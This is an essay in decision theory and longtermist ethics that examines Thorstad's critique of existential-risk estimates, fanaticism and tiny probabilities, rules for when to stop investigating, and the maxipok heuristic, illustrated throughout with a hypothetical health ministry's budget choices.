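Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that artificial intelligence might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He mentions it in a note and says that the question is too large for his paper. This is a serious gap, because his critics rely on that possibility more than on any other.

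### What if the risk isn't constant?

Nobody knows that the risk will stay at 20%. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this the main objection to Thorstad. It distinguishes a state risk, such as nuclear war, which we run for as long as the weapons exist, from a transition risk, which we run once. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. Superintelligent AI may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no risk. The post gives a 5–10% probability that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

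Even when the risk is constant, uncertainty about its size makes a large difference to the estimated chance of survival. The British government's Stern Review on climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving for 10,000 years is about 37%. If we consider the two rates equally likely, the average chance of survival is about 18%, some 4,000 times higher than at Stern's rate.

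Averaging has the same effect on Thorstad's results. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a single century of peril followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 20v. The ministry's programme would be worth about 800,000 lives, 400 times as much as the water. The gain stays below 0.2v only if we give the hopeful case less than one chance in 2,000. That much confidence about the next few thousand years would require very strong evidence, and Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, economics and space travel are far too weak to justify it.

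Bentham's Bulldog (2025) takes the same reply much further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which answers a different paper of Thorstad's that also criticises estimates for ignoring later risks. If there is only a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. But even then, if we give a 0.01% chance to a future of 10^52 people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 saves 10^26 lives in expectation.

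One reader of that post objected that the case for reducing risk now depends on a technology that can remove every other risk, and that fewer people believe in such a technology than in the danger. Another pointed out that, in ordinary life, larger promised rewards often have lower expected payoffs. This second objection has some force against a figure like 10^52 people, since a forecaster can always choose a larger number, but much less against a 5–10% chance of lasting safety, which is an ordinary sort of probability.

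Thorstad's limit therefore applies to people who believe that the present is dangerous and are almost certain that the danger will continue. They can accept it without changing their moral theory. For everyone else, the value of the cut depends on how low the risk might fall. Someone who gives one chance in a million to a future with a risk of one in a trillion per century should, on the same formula, value the cut at 20,000v because of that possibility alone. We may reasonably ask whether such a small probability of an enormous future should decide the matter.

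### The devil's deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

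Every trade seemed to be an improvement, but the result is clearly terrible. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory sometimes lets us refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- A reckless theory tells us to give up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of some much larger finite one.
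- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Repeating this trade takes us from certainty to any probability we like, however small, with each prospect better than the one before. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

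Expected value theory is reckless whenever value has no upper limit, so the ministry's difficulty with rockets is one case of a more general problem. A ministry that wants to avoid recklessness and keep a transitive theory has to be timid.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to be timid is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. Munthe objected that any threshold is arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas raise a more basic objection to the simplest form of the rule, that every outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. For example, an even chance of ten happy years is made up of very small chances of each particular way those years could go. If we ignored all of those small chances, we would ignore the ten years.

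They repair the rule by applying it only to the extremes. We rank a prospect's possible outcomes by value, set aside the best and the worst, each group with a total probability below the threshold, and compare the expected values of the rest. We use the extremes only to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas call this tail discounting.

Discounting small probabilities offers the dying person little protection. With a threshold of one in a million, the devil's first 13,800 or so trades would still count as improvements, and they would leave the person with roughly one chance in a million of surviving the night. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* instead discounts the drops in probability, and uses ordinary expected value when a drop is above the threshold. With the same threshold, this approach would recommend the first 6,900 trades, after which the chance of survival is one in a thousand.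 A higher threshold would stop the trading sooner, but we would also ignore dangers that any sensible person insures against.

Tail discounting does even less to limit spending on preventing extinction. If the chance of extinction this century is 20%, neither extinction nor survival is an extreme outcome. The ministry's programme would lower that chance to 19.99999%, and the full reduction would count under the rule.

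The ministry could ignore the programme only by applying the threshold to the chance that its own money makes the difference, which is one in ten million. But if a million ministries could each lower the risk of extinction by that amount, together they would cut it from 20% to 10%. Applying the threshold this way would limit what each ministry spends, but if they all did so, none would act and the risk would stay at 20%, which would be a disastrous result.

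The threshold also creates a strange jump in value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that creating 10^80 happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it.

### Putting a ceiling on value

The other main way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Each additional happy life might add value, but less and less, so that the total never passes some ceiling. This does limit spending for everyone. If no future can be worth more than saving 10^12 lives, the ministry's programme is worth at most 100,000 lives. The ministry should return to spending on water once another €100 million would lower the chance of extinction by less than one in 500 million.

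However, the theory doesn't determine where the ceiling should be. If we lower it to 10^10 lives, the programme is worth at most 1,000 lives, and the water is immediately the better choice. An absolute version of Munthe's "good enough" would face the same difficulty, because it needs a point at which further lives stop mattering.

Being unusually cautious doesn't remove the need for a limit on how good an outcome can be. Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. But Beckstead and Thomas explain that a tiny chance still counts for something on her theory, so without such a limit, a large enough prize will always outweigh that caution.

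Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timid theories in general, whether they use a ceiling or a threshold. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but in 1% of the cases where it is switched on, it will malfunction and save only 999. This is surely an improvement. She keeps making such offers, each time multiplying the number saved by ten and reducing the number saved in a malfunction by one. After 1,000 offers, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original. A timid theory may imply that it isn't, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%.

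A ceiling on value can also make distant events matter in odd ways. If enough people have already lived happily in remote galaxies, the universe may be so close to its maximum value that relieving poverty on Earth would hardly improve it. In another of their examples, a fair coin decides between 10^10 years of happy life and an hour of misery. If 10^10 happy years is already close to the ceiling, we should refuse to extend the happy life to 10^80 years in exchange for adding one second to the misery, although few people would refuse.

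### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that we should accept the gambles. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either give it to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense, which is nearly the same as recklessness, is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. If fanaticism is true, the donor should fund the positronium research.

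Wilkinson doesn't trust the widespread feeling that this is absurd. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we treat 1% as zero, our intuitions about one in a billion aren't very reliable. This is a good reason to discount the feeling, but it also weakens any argument for fanaticism that relies on one of the devil's later trades seeming appealing, because the probabilities there are just as small.

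Wilkinson also replies to Bradley Monton, who argues that maximising expected value gives better results only over many repetitions, and that each of us lives only once. Wilkinson grants that this may be a reason to refuse such gambles with our own lives. But he argues that morality concerns the whole world, where countless people face such choices, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

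His positive case includes a dilemma about scale. Suppose saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two. It seems that saving two for certain should then be better than a 90% chance of saving four, because we have only doubled the number of lives. To reject fanaticism, we must either give up this principle or accept that an arbitrarily small change in probability can matter more than any change in value. A bounded theory violates the principle, while tail discounting lets small changes in probability matter this much.

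Wilkinson thinks an argument about ancient Egypt is stronger still. A choice we make today can't affect how happy the Egyptians were, so their happiness shouldn't affect which option is better. He argues that anyone who denies fanaticism has to let their happiness matter in some cases. Ministries in two possible worlds could then face identical choices and be right to choose differently, because the Egyptians had been happier in one world than in the other. In such a case, an official would need to find out how happy the Egyptians had been before deciding whether to fund a clinic. Russell and Goodsell have since criticised this argument, and Wilkinson (2023) defends its premises against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

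These are real problems with being timid, but fanaticism has problems too, and it sets no limit on spending. Beckstead and Thomas use the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth of 8 and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible prize is finite, so a reckless agent would swap any prize for another turn, even a prize larger than anyone has ever won. They show that every reckless theory that satisfies some very plausible conditions has this kind of problem, whether or not it uses expected value.

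A reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, given equally modest assumptions. A ministry that built the rockets because of 10^16 future lives would have to abandon them if someone proposed a project with a slightly better chance of producing infinitely many. So if fanaticism justifies a budget for preventing extinction, it also justifies giving that budget to a church that offers better odds of an infinite benefit, as in Pascal's wager.

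The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the trilemma by refusing to choose. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people can sometimes violate it without being irrational, as they did for most of history. This seems reasonable when every available theory has consequences that almost nobody can accept. A ministry that agrees with him can refuse to shut down the water supply to pay for another rocket without a formula that explains the refusal, but it would also have to decide without one how many rockets to build before refusing.

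## When should people with limited time and knowledge stop investigating and act?

A ministry that won't shut down the water supply for another rocket must still stop studying its options at some point and choose one. Courts and drug regulators use rules to decide when to stop, and Munthe finds this good enough for ordinary decisions. In a civil court, each side must submit its evidence by a deadline, and one side carries the burden of proof. If that side hasn't met the required standard by the end of the hearing, it loses, even if the judge is still unsure what happened.

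Rules like these leave real doubt. Suppose 6,000 patients take a drug in the trials that its regulator requires, and the drug kills one patient in 50,000. There is almost a 90% chance that nobody dies of it during the trials and the regulator approves it. The regulator can accept this risk because patients need the drug now, and because it can withdraw the drug if people start dying.

Neither reason helps much when the possible harm is the destruction of everything. Munthe thinks that no benefit of a prompt decision could then outweigh making sure, and nobody would be left to withdraw the approval. A court's ordinary rule suits disputes in which either mistake is bearable. If a court applied it to a particle accelerator, the neighbours would lose and the experiment would go ahead unless they could prove that it would create a black hole that would destroy the planet. *Uncertain Risks* (2022)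 claims that if a science experiment ever destroys the Earth, it will be a failure of law, because the law can't deal with uncertain risks. Johnson (2017) warns that people can protect an experiment from challenge by manipulating how they frame the risk. He still thinks that courts can and must judge such cases, using qualitative reasoning because the usual risk assessment works badly. He seems right that they must, since a court that declines to judge lets the experiment go ahead.

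So a rule can end an inquiry into an ultimate harm, but it needs a better justification than the usual one. Munthe's second solution is to look for that justification in human psychology.

### Limits set in advance

Munthe relies on two tendencies. People are more willing to begin a long, ambitious project if it has a concrete plan, with conditions for finishing it or giving it up. He thinks this is because they dislike committing effort to vague prospects. If they begin without such conditions, they resist ever ending the project because, in his view, they keep finding new reasons to continue.

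If he is right, the danger in practice is that people will spend almost nothing on existential risks, the opposite of a black hole, because one enormous threat after another paralyses them or makes them act irrationally. Meanwhile, work on serious but lesser dangers keeps growing long after it has stopped being worthwhile. Munthe concludes that anyone who takes existential risk seriously should set "end- and exit-points" for the work in advance. For example, the health ministry could fund a three-year programme that ends when forty laboratories have new air filters, and abandon it after a year if no laboratory has agreed to take part.

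A few people do devote themselves to existential risk without any such plan. Munthe doesn't count them as evidence against his view, because he thinks they spend irrational amounts of time on whichever risk happened to catch their attention, and that they persuade no one else.

He considers this solution only slightly more promising than his "good enough" option, because he hasn't worked out where the end-points should go either. But these end-points can be somewhat arbitrary, because a practical limit only has to work reasonably well, while a theoretical standard has to be correct. For example, if the treasury will fund a three-year programme but would never fund a ten-year one, nobody has to prove that three years is better than three and a half.

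Munthe cites no studies of either tendency and trusts readers to recognise them from their own surroundings, as most probably will. A bigger problem is that his argument supports setting a limit at the start better than it supports stopping when the limit is reached. Suppose the three years are over, the staff are keen to continue and some doubt remains. The limit has already served its purpose of getting the programme started, and the theory that made the risk seem urgent still supports a fourth year. Our habit of prolonging projects is a fault when the danger is modest, but here it leads people to do what the theory recommends.

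The best reason to stop anyway is that the ministry will want to start other programmes, and the treasury will stop believing in three-year plans if every one becomes permanent. This reason supports keeping to most limits, but it is weaker for a programme that the ministry never expects to repeat.

### Satisficing and the regress

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon questioned the economic model in which people assign a value and a probability to every outcome and pick the best option. He found no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often set an "aspiration level" and look for an option that meets it, a method now known as satisficing.

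One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. A higher price would be better, but the offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another example is chess, where he estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he could examine fewer than 100 of them. He also noted that someone who searches this way doesn't need to estimate what more information would cost.

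Satisficing can lead people to reject good options when each criterion has its own cutoff, because strength on one can't make up for falling short on another. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, imagines someone booking a conference hotel who wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one near the top of her price range.

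This rigidity is a nuisance in a hotel search, but it is useful when one cause has stakes large enough to absorb the whole budget. Suppose the ministry accepts only budgets that keep the existing wells running and reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic by at least a certain amount. A budget that puts everything into rockets fails, even with 10^16 lives at stake, because no gain in safety can make up for dry wells. The ministry will regret this rule if closing a single well would ever free enough money to reduce the risk enormously.

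Someone still has to choose the aspiration level, and could spend any amount of time choosing it. Before the ministry decides whether to approve a new crop, it can ask how long to study the crop, then how carefully to work out how long to study it, and so on without end. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight remarked that the rational thing to do is to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and resources it takes. But judging whether it is worth them also takes deliberation.

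Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, showed that we can follow this regress beyond every finite level and reach a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions. In that model, the agent chooses the option that looks best. Mongin also discussed the regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, but Thorstad reports that Mongin found a solution only for procedures that lead to the same act whatever the evidence. It would be foolish to use such a procedure for decisions like whether to approve a crop.

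Lipman's result removes the worry that optimising under limits is inconsistent, but it doesn't help an official with a deadline. Thorstad doubts that people with limited abilities face a problem like this at all, because each further level takes much more effort to solve and soon adds very little. In practice, a habit or a deadline ends the regress, though nobody has shown that the habit or deadline is the best possible one. A limit of Munthe's kind can also end the regress.

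### How many studies?

Suppose the ministry still tries to calculate when to stop investigating. It can save one life with clean water for every €50,000 it spends, so we can measure everything in lives. Each study costs €500,000, which could save 10 lives. The danger has an expected loss of 200 lives, and each study halves the remaining expected loss.

The first study saves 100 lives, the second 50, the third 25 and the fourth 12.5. The fifth would save only 6.25, less than it costs, so the ministry should stop after four. If the expected loss is 200,000 lives, the fourteenth study saves about 12 and the fifteenth only about 6, so the ministry should pay for fourteen. A loss a thousand times larger therefore justifies a research budget only three and a half times larger.

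Research may not pay off this quickly. Suppose instead that an initial loss of L falls to L/(n + 1) after n studies. The nth study then saves

L/n − L/(n + 1) = L/(n(n + 1)).

When L is 200, the fourth study saves exactly 10 lives, just enough to justify its cost. When L is 200,000, the 140th study saves slightly more than 10 lives and the 141st slightly less, so the ministry should pay for 140.

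The table also includes a case in which each study reduces the loss by 20 lives until it reaches zero. The last column represents a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^16 lives.

| Effect of research | Expected loss of 200 | Expected loss of 200,000 | Expected loss of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each study halves the loss | 4 studies | 14 | 29 |
| The loss falls to L/(n + 1) | 4 studies | 140 | 31,622 |
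| Each study removes 20 lives | 10 studies | 10,000 | 500 million |

In the last column, the research costs €14.5 million in the top row and €250 trillion in the bottom row. Even with 10^16 lives at stake, research doesn't become a black hole if each study halves the danger. The limit on research depends on how fast its returns fall, which decision-makers seldom know.

Running one study first doesn't help much in deciding how many to plan for. The first study halves the expected loss in both of the top two rows, so a ministry facing an expected loss of 200,000 can't tell from that study whether to plan for 14 studies or 140. The ministry also can't observe the expected loss directly. It has only estimates from before and after each study, and the people who make them may bias them to keep their jobs.

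The arithmetic partly supports Munthe's tolerance of arbitrary limits. With a loss of 200,000 and the slower pattern in the middle row, the studies and the remaining loss together account for 2,818 lives if the ministry stops at the best moment, and fewer than 3,000 if it stops anywhere between 100 and 200 studies. A limit of 14, however, would raise the total to about 13,500. If each study instead halves the loss, the total is 1,400 with a limit of 140 and about 150 with a limit of 14. A ministry that can't tell which pattern holds therefore risks far more lives by planning for 14 studies than by planning for 140.

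### Choosing without probabilities

These calculations assume that the ministry can quantify the expected loss. Policy analysts speak of "deep uncertainty" when people can list several possible futures but can't rank them by likelihood, or know only that they don't know. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, a rule that some of these analysts recommend. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) define it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

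Suppose a ministry has ten models of pandemic risk that fit the evidence equally well. One programme gives the best result on four of them and a disaster on the other six. Another is never the best but is acceptable on nine. A robust satisficer chooses the second because it is acceptable on more models. The philosopher John Broome would instead have the ministry make its best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad attribute the appeal of robustness to the worry that a policy that is best on one guess may be catastrophic on others that the evidence doesn't exclude.

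Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a method for applying the rule. In a 2000 study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They used a computer to find 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate, then picked out the five factors that mattered most. In each resulting scenario they measured a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that scenario. The combination did best when there was at least a moderate probability both of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. After a comparison like this, analysts using the method search for futures in which the favoured policy does badly, and use them to improve it.

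Analysts could also choose the policy that is best on the most models. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each voter has one vote, and show that similar policies can split the vote in the same way. If a mixture of tax and subsidy is best on 60% of the models and the tax alone on 40%, the mixture wins. But if we divide the mixture into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, each may be best on only 30%, and the tax wins. Counting the models on which each policy is acceptable avoids this, provided that "acceptable" has a fixed meaning.

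For that reason they reject regret as the standard and prefer an absolute threshold. They also point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Munthe also preferred an absolute standard, and again someone has to choose that standard.

A more technical objection is that counting models implicitly assigns probabilities, because it treats each model as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that when the models are sets of probabilities, a share of the models isn't the probability of anything if none of them is the single correct one. They admit that this reply doesn't work for a list of possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. Counting is also open to manipulation, because an official who likes a programme can add five near-copies of the model that favours it.

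Robust satisficing compares options that are already available, whereas Simon's seller is still searching, so the method does not determine when to stop investigating. But it can make stopping easier. If one programme is acceptable on nine models out of ten and no affordable study could change that, the ministry can act without knowing which model is right. People using the method must still judge when to end the analysis. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes planners who test designs for flood walls and repeat the process until they are satisfied that they understand their options.

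Nobody yet knows how well such decisions turn out in the long run, because the method is recent, its effects may take centuries to appear, and existing studies look at how officials use it today. Mogensen and Thorstad think its appeal must therefore come mainly from intuitions about good decisions.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Some doubts may survive any amount of research. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will then conceive different children, and those children will go on to do different things. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another over the whole of history.

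Greaves doesn't think this should trouble us when we decide. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but leaving her on the pavement might do so in exactly the same way. We should give these possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out when we calculate expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness, and the ministry has no reason to investigate it.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reason to think one act has better long-run effects, some reason to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Evaluators mainly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, both directly and through its effect on birth rates, and there are reasonable arguments that this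 is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't cancel them out. The same problem arises with the ministry's clean water.

Greaves represents this state of mind with a set of probability functions that disagree about which act is best. She considers three rules for choosing an act given such a set. A permissive rule allows an act unless some other act is better according to every function. This would let the ministry choose freely between water and pandemic work, as if they were equally good, but it doesn't explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. A strict rule allows an act only if no function ranks another act above it, so it allows neither choice. Under the third rule, which Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either choice is allowed.

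None of these rules gives the ministry a reason to wait. Another year of study would also have long-run effects that nobody can weigh, so if the strict rule forbids both the water work and the pandemic work, it probably forbids waiting too.

Greaves herself doubts how deep the problem is. People face choices with the same structure when they pick a degree, have children or vote on taxes, and most of them use sensible judgement to decide. We would worry about someone who could never make such choices. She leaves open whether donors who hesitate over bednets are making the same mistake or whether their unease has a different source. The ministry can still study questions that might change its choice, such as how much birth rates fall when fewer children die, but it shouldn't delay providing the water until it knows the total effect on history.

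### Is this ideal calculation with extra costs?

A critic might say that this is not a separate kind of reasoning, because an ideal calculator who knew how tired and stubborn officials are would include those facts in the calculation and choose the same end-points. Munthe raises this possibility in a note. He replies that including foreseeable implementation problems in the theory would mean giving up the distinction between ideal theory and pragmatics, and he leaves that project for another occasion.

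The critic is largely right about what makes a limit good. We judge limits by whether people do better with them than without them, which is also how Hare thought we should choose everyday moral principles. But officials who keep to a limit behave differently from officials who repeat the calculation. In the earlier example, an expected loss of L = 200,000 lives falls to L/(n + 1) after n studies. Officials who have grown attached to the project may think each further study will save twice as many lives as it will. They will then stop after 199 studies instead of 140, even if they count the cost of every study correctly. If they find a new reason to continue each year, they will never stop.

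Counting the time and effort spent deliberating doesn't correct this mistake, because the officials are wrong about the benefits of continuing. They could try to correct for their bias, but they would have to estimate it themselves while wanting to continue. A limit of 150 that they can't reopen would protect them without that estimate. An ideal calculator could explain why the limit works, but the officials don't need to follow the explanation to benefit from the limit.

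### Do limits excuse neglect?

A ministry that wants to avoid thinking about extinction could limit investigation to one study, call that limit pragmatic, and even cite Munthe's remark that some arbitrariness is acceptable.

Munthe's password example suggests a partial reply, since a limit of one study could be as useless as a password that anyone can guess. But he gives no way to tell when a limit is too low. His account also needs to require people who defend a limit to name the failure it prevents and explain why a higher limit wouldn't prevent it. If the treasury would have paid for 100 studies and the staff would have completed them, the ministry can't defend a limit of 14 by appealing to human nature. The example of the 200,000 lives also gives the ministry a reason to choose the longer programme when it doesn't know how quickly research produces useful results.

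Stopping at a sensible limit can still be the wrong decision. Many followers of Simon count an act as rational if it results from a rational way of deciding, but Thorstad argues that we should assess the act and the way of deciding separately. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Relying on quick answers may be a reasonable way to save effort, but the answer that comes to mind, that the ball costs ten cents, is wrong. It costs five. Similarly, officials who stop at a sensible limit and miss a danger may not deserve any blame, but if one more study would have revealed the danger, they should have run it.

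Munthe could also answer that we already neglect extreme risks, and that limits would reduce this neglect. Researchers could test this claim, since it is about how people behave. For example, a treasury could offer some departments money for work on extreme risks with a fixed end date, offer others the same money without an end date, and see which projects start and which finish.

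## Can a simple rule stand in for the full calculation?

With a limit on research, the health ministry's officials know when to decide, but they still need a way to choose. To maximise expected value over the whole future, they would have to estimate how long humanity might last, how many people will live, how good their lives will be, and how each project would change all of this. A simpler rule would be useful if it needed less information and led to roughly the same choices.

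Bostrom proposes a simple rule, maxipok, because his calculations imply that an existential catastrophe would be extremely bad. When we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, he says, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

The simple rule works perfectly if every future without a catastrophe has the same value, V, and every future with one has a value of 0. An action with a probability P of avoiding catastrophe then has an expected value of PV. However large V is, the action with the highest P is best, so the ministry can choose without knowing whether the future will contain 10^16 lives or 10^52.

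Bostrom writes that "at best, maxipok is a rule of thumb". He thinks it helps us set priorities because altruism is scarce and people waste much of it on projects that feel good but achieve little. Maxipok is therefore a decision procedure, and expected value remains the criterion behind it. A ministry also has duties to its own citizens that don't come from impersonal concern for humankind. Maxipok can rank the projects that compete for the ministry's altruistic spending, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget should be altruistic.

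Bostrom contrasts maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is best. We can never remove existential risk completely, so the worst outcome of every action includes extinction. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, because maximin would favour whatever benefits us most if the end is near.

### The world-government case

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok can lead us to choose the worse option even if the far future matters most. They compare each action x with a baseline, b, in which we waste the time or money that we control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if we take it and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If we set the value of a catastrophe at 0, the action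 changes expected value by

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from making the future better if we avoid catastrophe. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to 0%. It would also make society less diverse and permanently more authoritarian, which would lower the value of the future by 5%.

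If we ignore other risks and set Kb at 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, but someone following maxipok would still choose it because it makes extinction less likely.

The result in this example depends on how long the danger lasts. The world government removes a risk for one century, but the loss of value is permanent. If the 1% risk would instead return in each of six centuries without a world government, humanity's chance of surviving all six would be 0.99^6, or about 94%. If nearly all the value of the future comes after that, the world government is slightly better, because it secures 95% of that value for certain.

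A defender of maxipok would struggle to count the permanent loss of freedom as an existential catastrophe, because the definition requires a drastic loss of potential and 5% is hardly drastic. If the definition covered every permanent loss, however small, the ministry would have to estimate how good each possible future would be, which is the work maxipok was meant to avoid.

### Are there only two kinds of future?

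Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can produce a future in between. If this is true, Kx hardly differs from Kb, and we can usually ignore trajectory impact.

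Even then, maxipok works only if the differences among good futures are small compared with our effect on the risk. The ministry's pandemic programme lowers the chance of extinction by only one in ten million. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, a project that made the futures in which it survives one millionth better would be worth eight times as much. MacAskill and Assadi therefore also assume, in maxipok's favour, that we can change the probability of catastrophe meaningfully.

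One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. They doubt this would happen under an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Wealth might help, since people who have bought everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on doing good, but they may also spend it on endless temples to a god or on becoming richer than everyone else.

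A ceiling on value could also make most good futures nearly equal. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of 100 billion free and very happy people, which by common-sense standards is close to the best possible. For Dichotomy to follow, the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already. MacAskill and Assadi find it implausible that suffering has a similar limit. Without one, some futures could be far worse than extinction, and reducing the risk of extinction could lower expected value.

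A third possibility is that the best uses of resources are so good that everything else is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. They remain agnostic, which seems right, because neither finding is strong evidence about the best experiences that future minds could have.

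Their best argument against Dichotomy applies even if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the others. Different groups may divide up the resources of space, and if one group controls 30% and uses it perfectly while the rest waste theirs, the future has about 30% of its possible value. The argument is most convincing if only a few groups divide the resources. With millions of independent groups, good and bad uses might average out, so that most futures have about the same total value. In that case, helping humanity survive until the resources are divided could again matter most.

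Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If we think it equally likely that futures fall into two clusters and that they are spread evenly between worthless and perfect, we should expect a good chance of a future in between. The two-cluster view could still dominate the calculation if its best futures were enormously better. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this reasoning would make us follow the most extreme view, and we could always imagine one with even higher stakes.

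Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The ministry could then ignore a bad constitution, since people would eventually replace it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against the original. They also suggest that star systems may be easy to defend, so the first groups to settle them could keep them. They think some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely as extinction this century. These mechanisms are plausible, but no known institution has lasted even a million years.

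### How should we judge a rule of thumb?

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with nearly the best overall impact also has nearly the best existential impact. One reader replied in an online discussion that this claim is much stronger than Bostrom's rule of thumb. We should judge a heuristic by how often it guides people well compared with other heuristics, since it isn't true or false. Maxipok fails in the world-government case, but any rule simple enough to be useful will sometimes fail.

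This is a fair reply, but the size of the failures matters as well as their number. Suppose officials repeatedly choose between a safer option and the status quo. In 95% of these choices, the safer option raises expected value by 0.01, and in the other 5% it lowers it by 0.04, as in the world-government case. Officials who always choose the safer option gain an average of 0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.0075, per choice. If each failure instead lowered expected value by more than 0.19, they would do better by always keeping the status quo, even though maxipok would still be right in 95% of cases.

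Officials could instead follow maxipok except when the safer option would permanently entrench a government. If they recognised every such case, they would gain 0.0095 per choice. But they might also claim that good proposals they dislike would cause permanent entrenchment. If they wrongly rejected more than about 21% of the good proposals, they would do worse than by following maxipok without exceptions.

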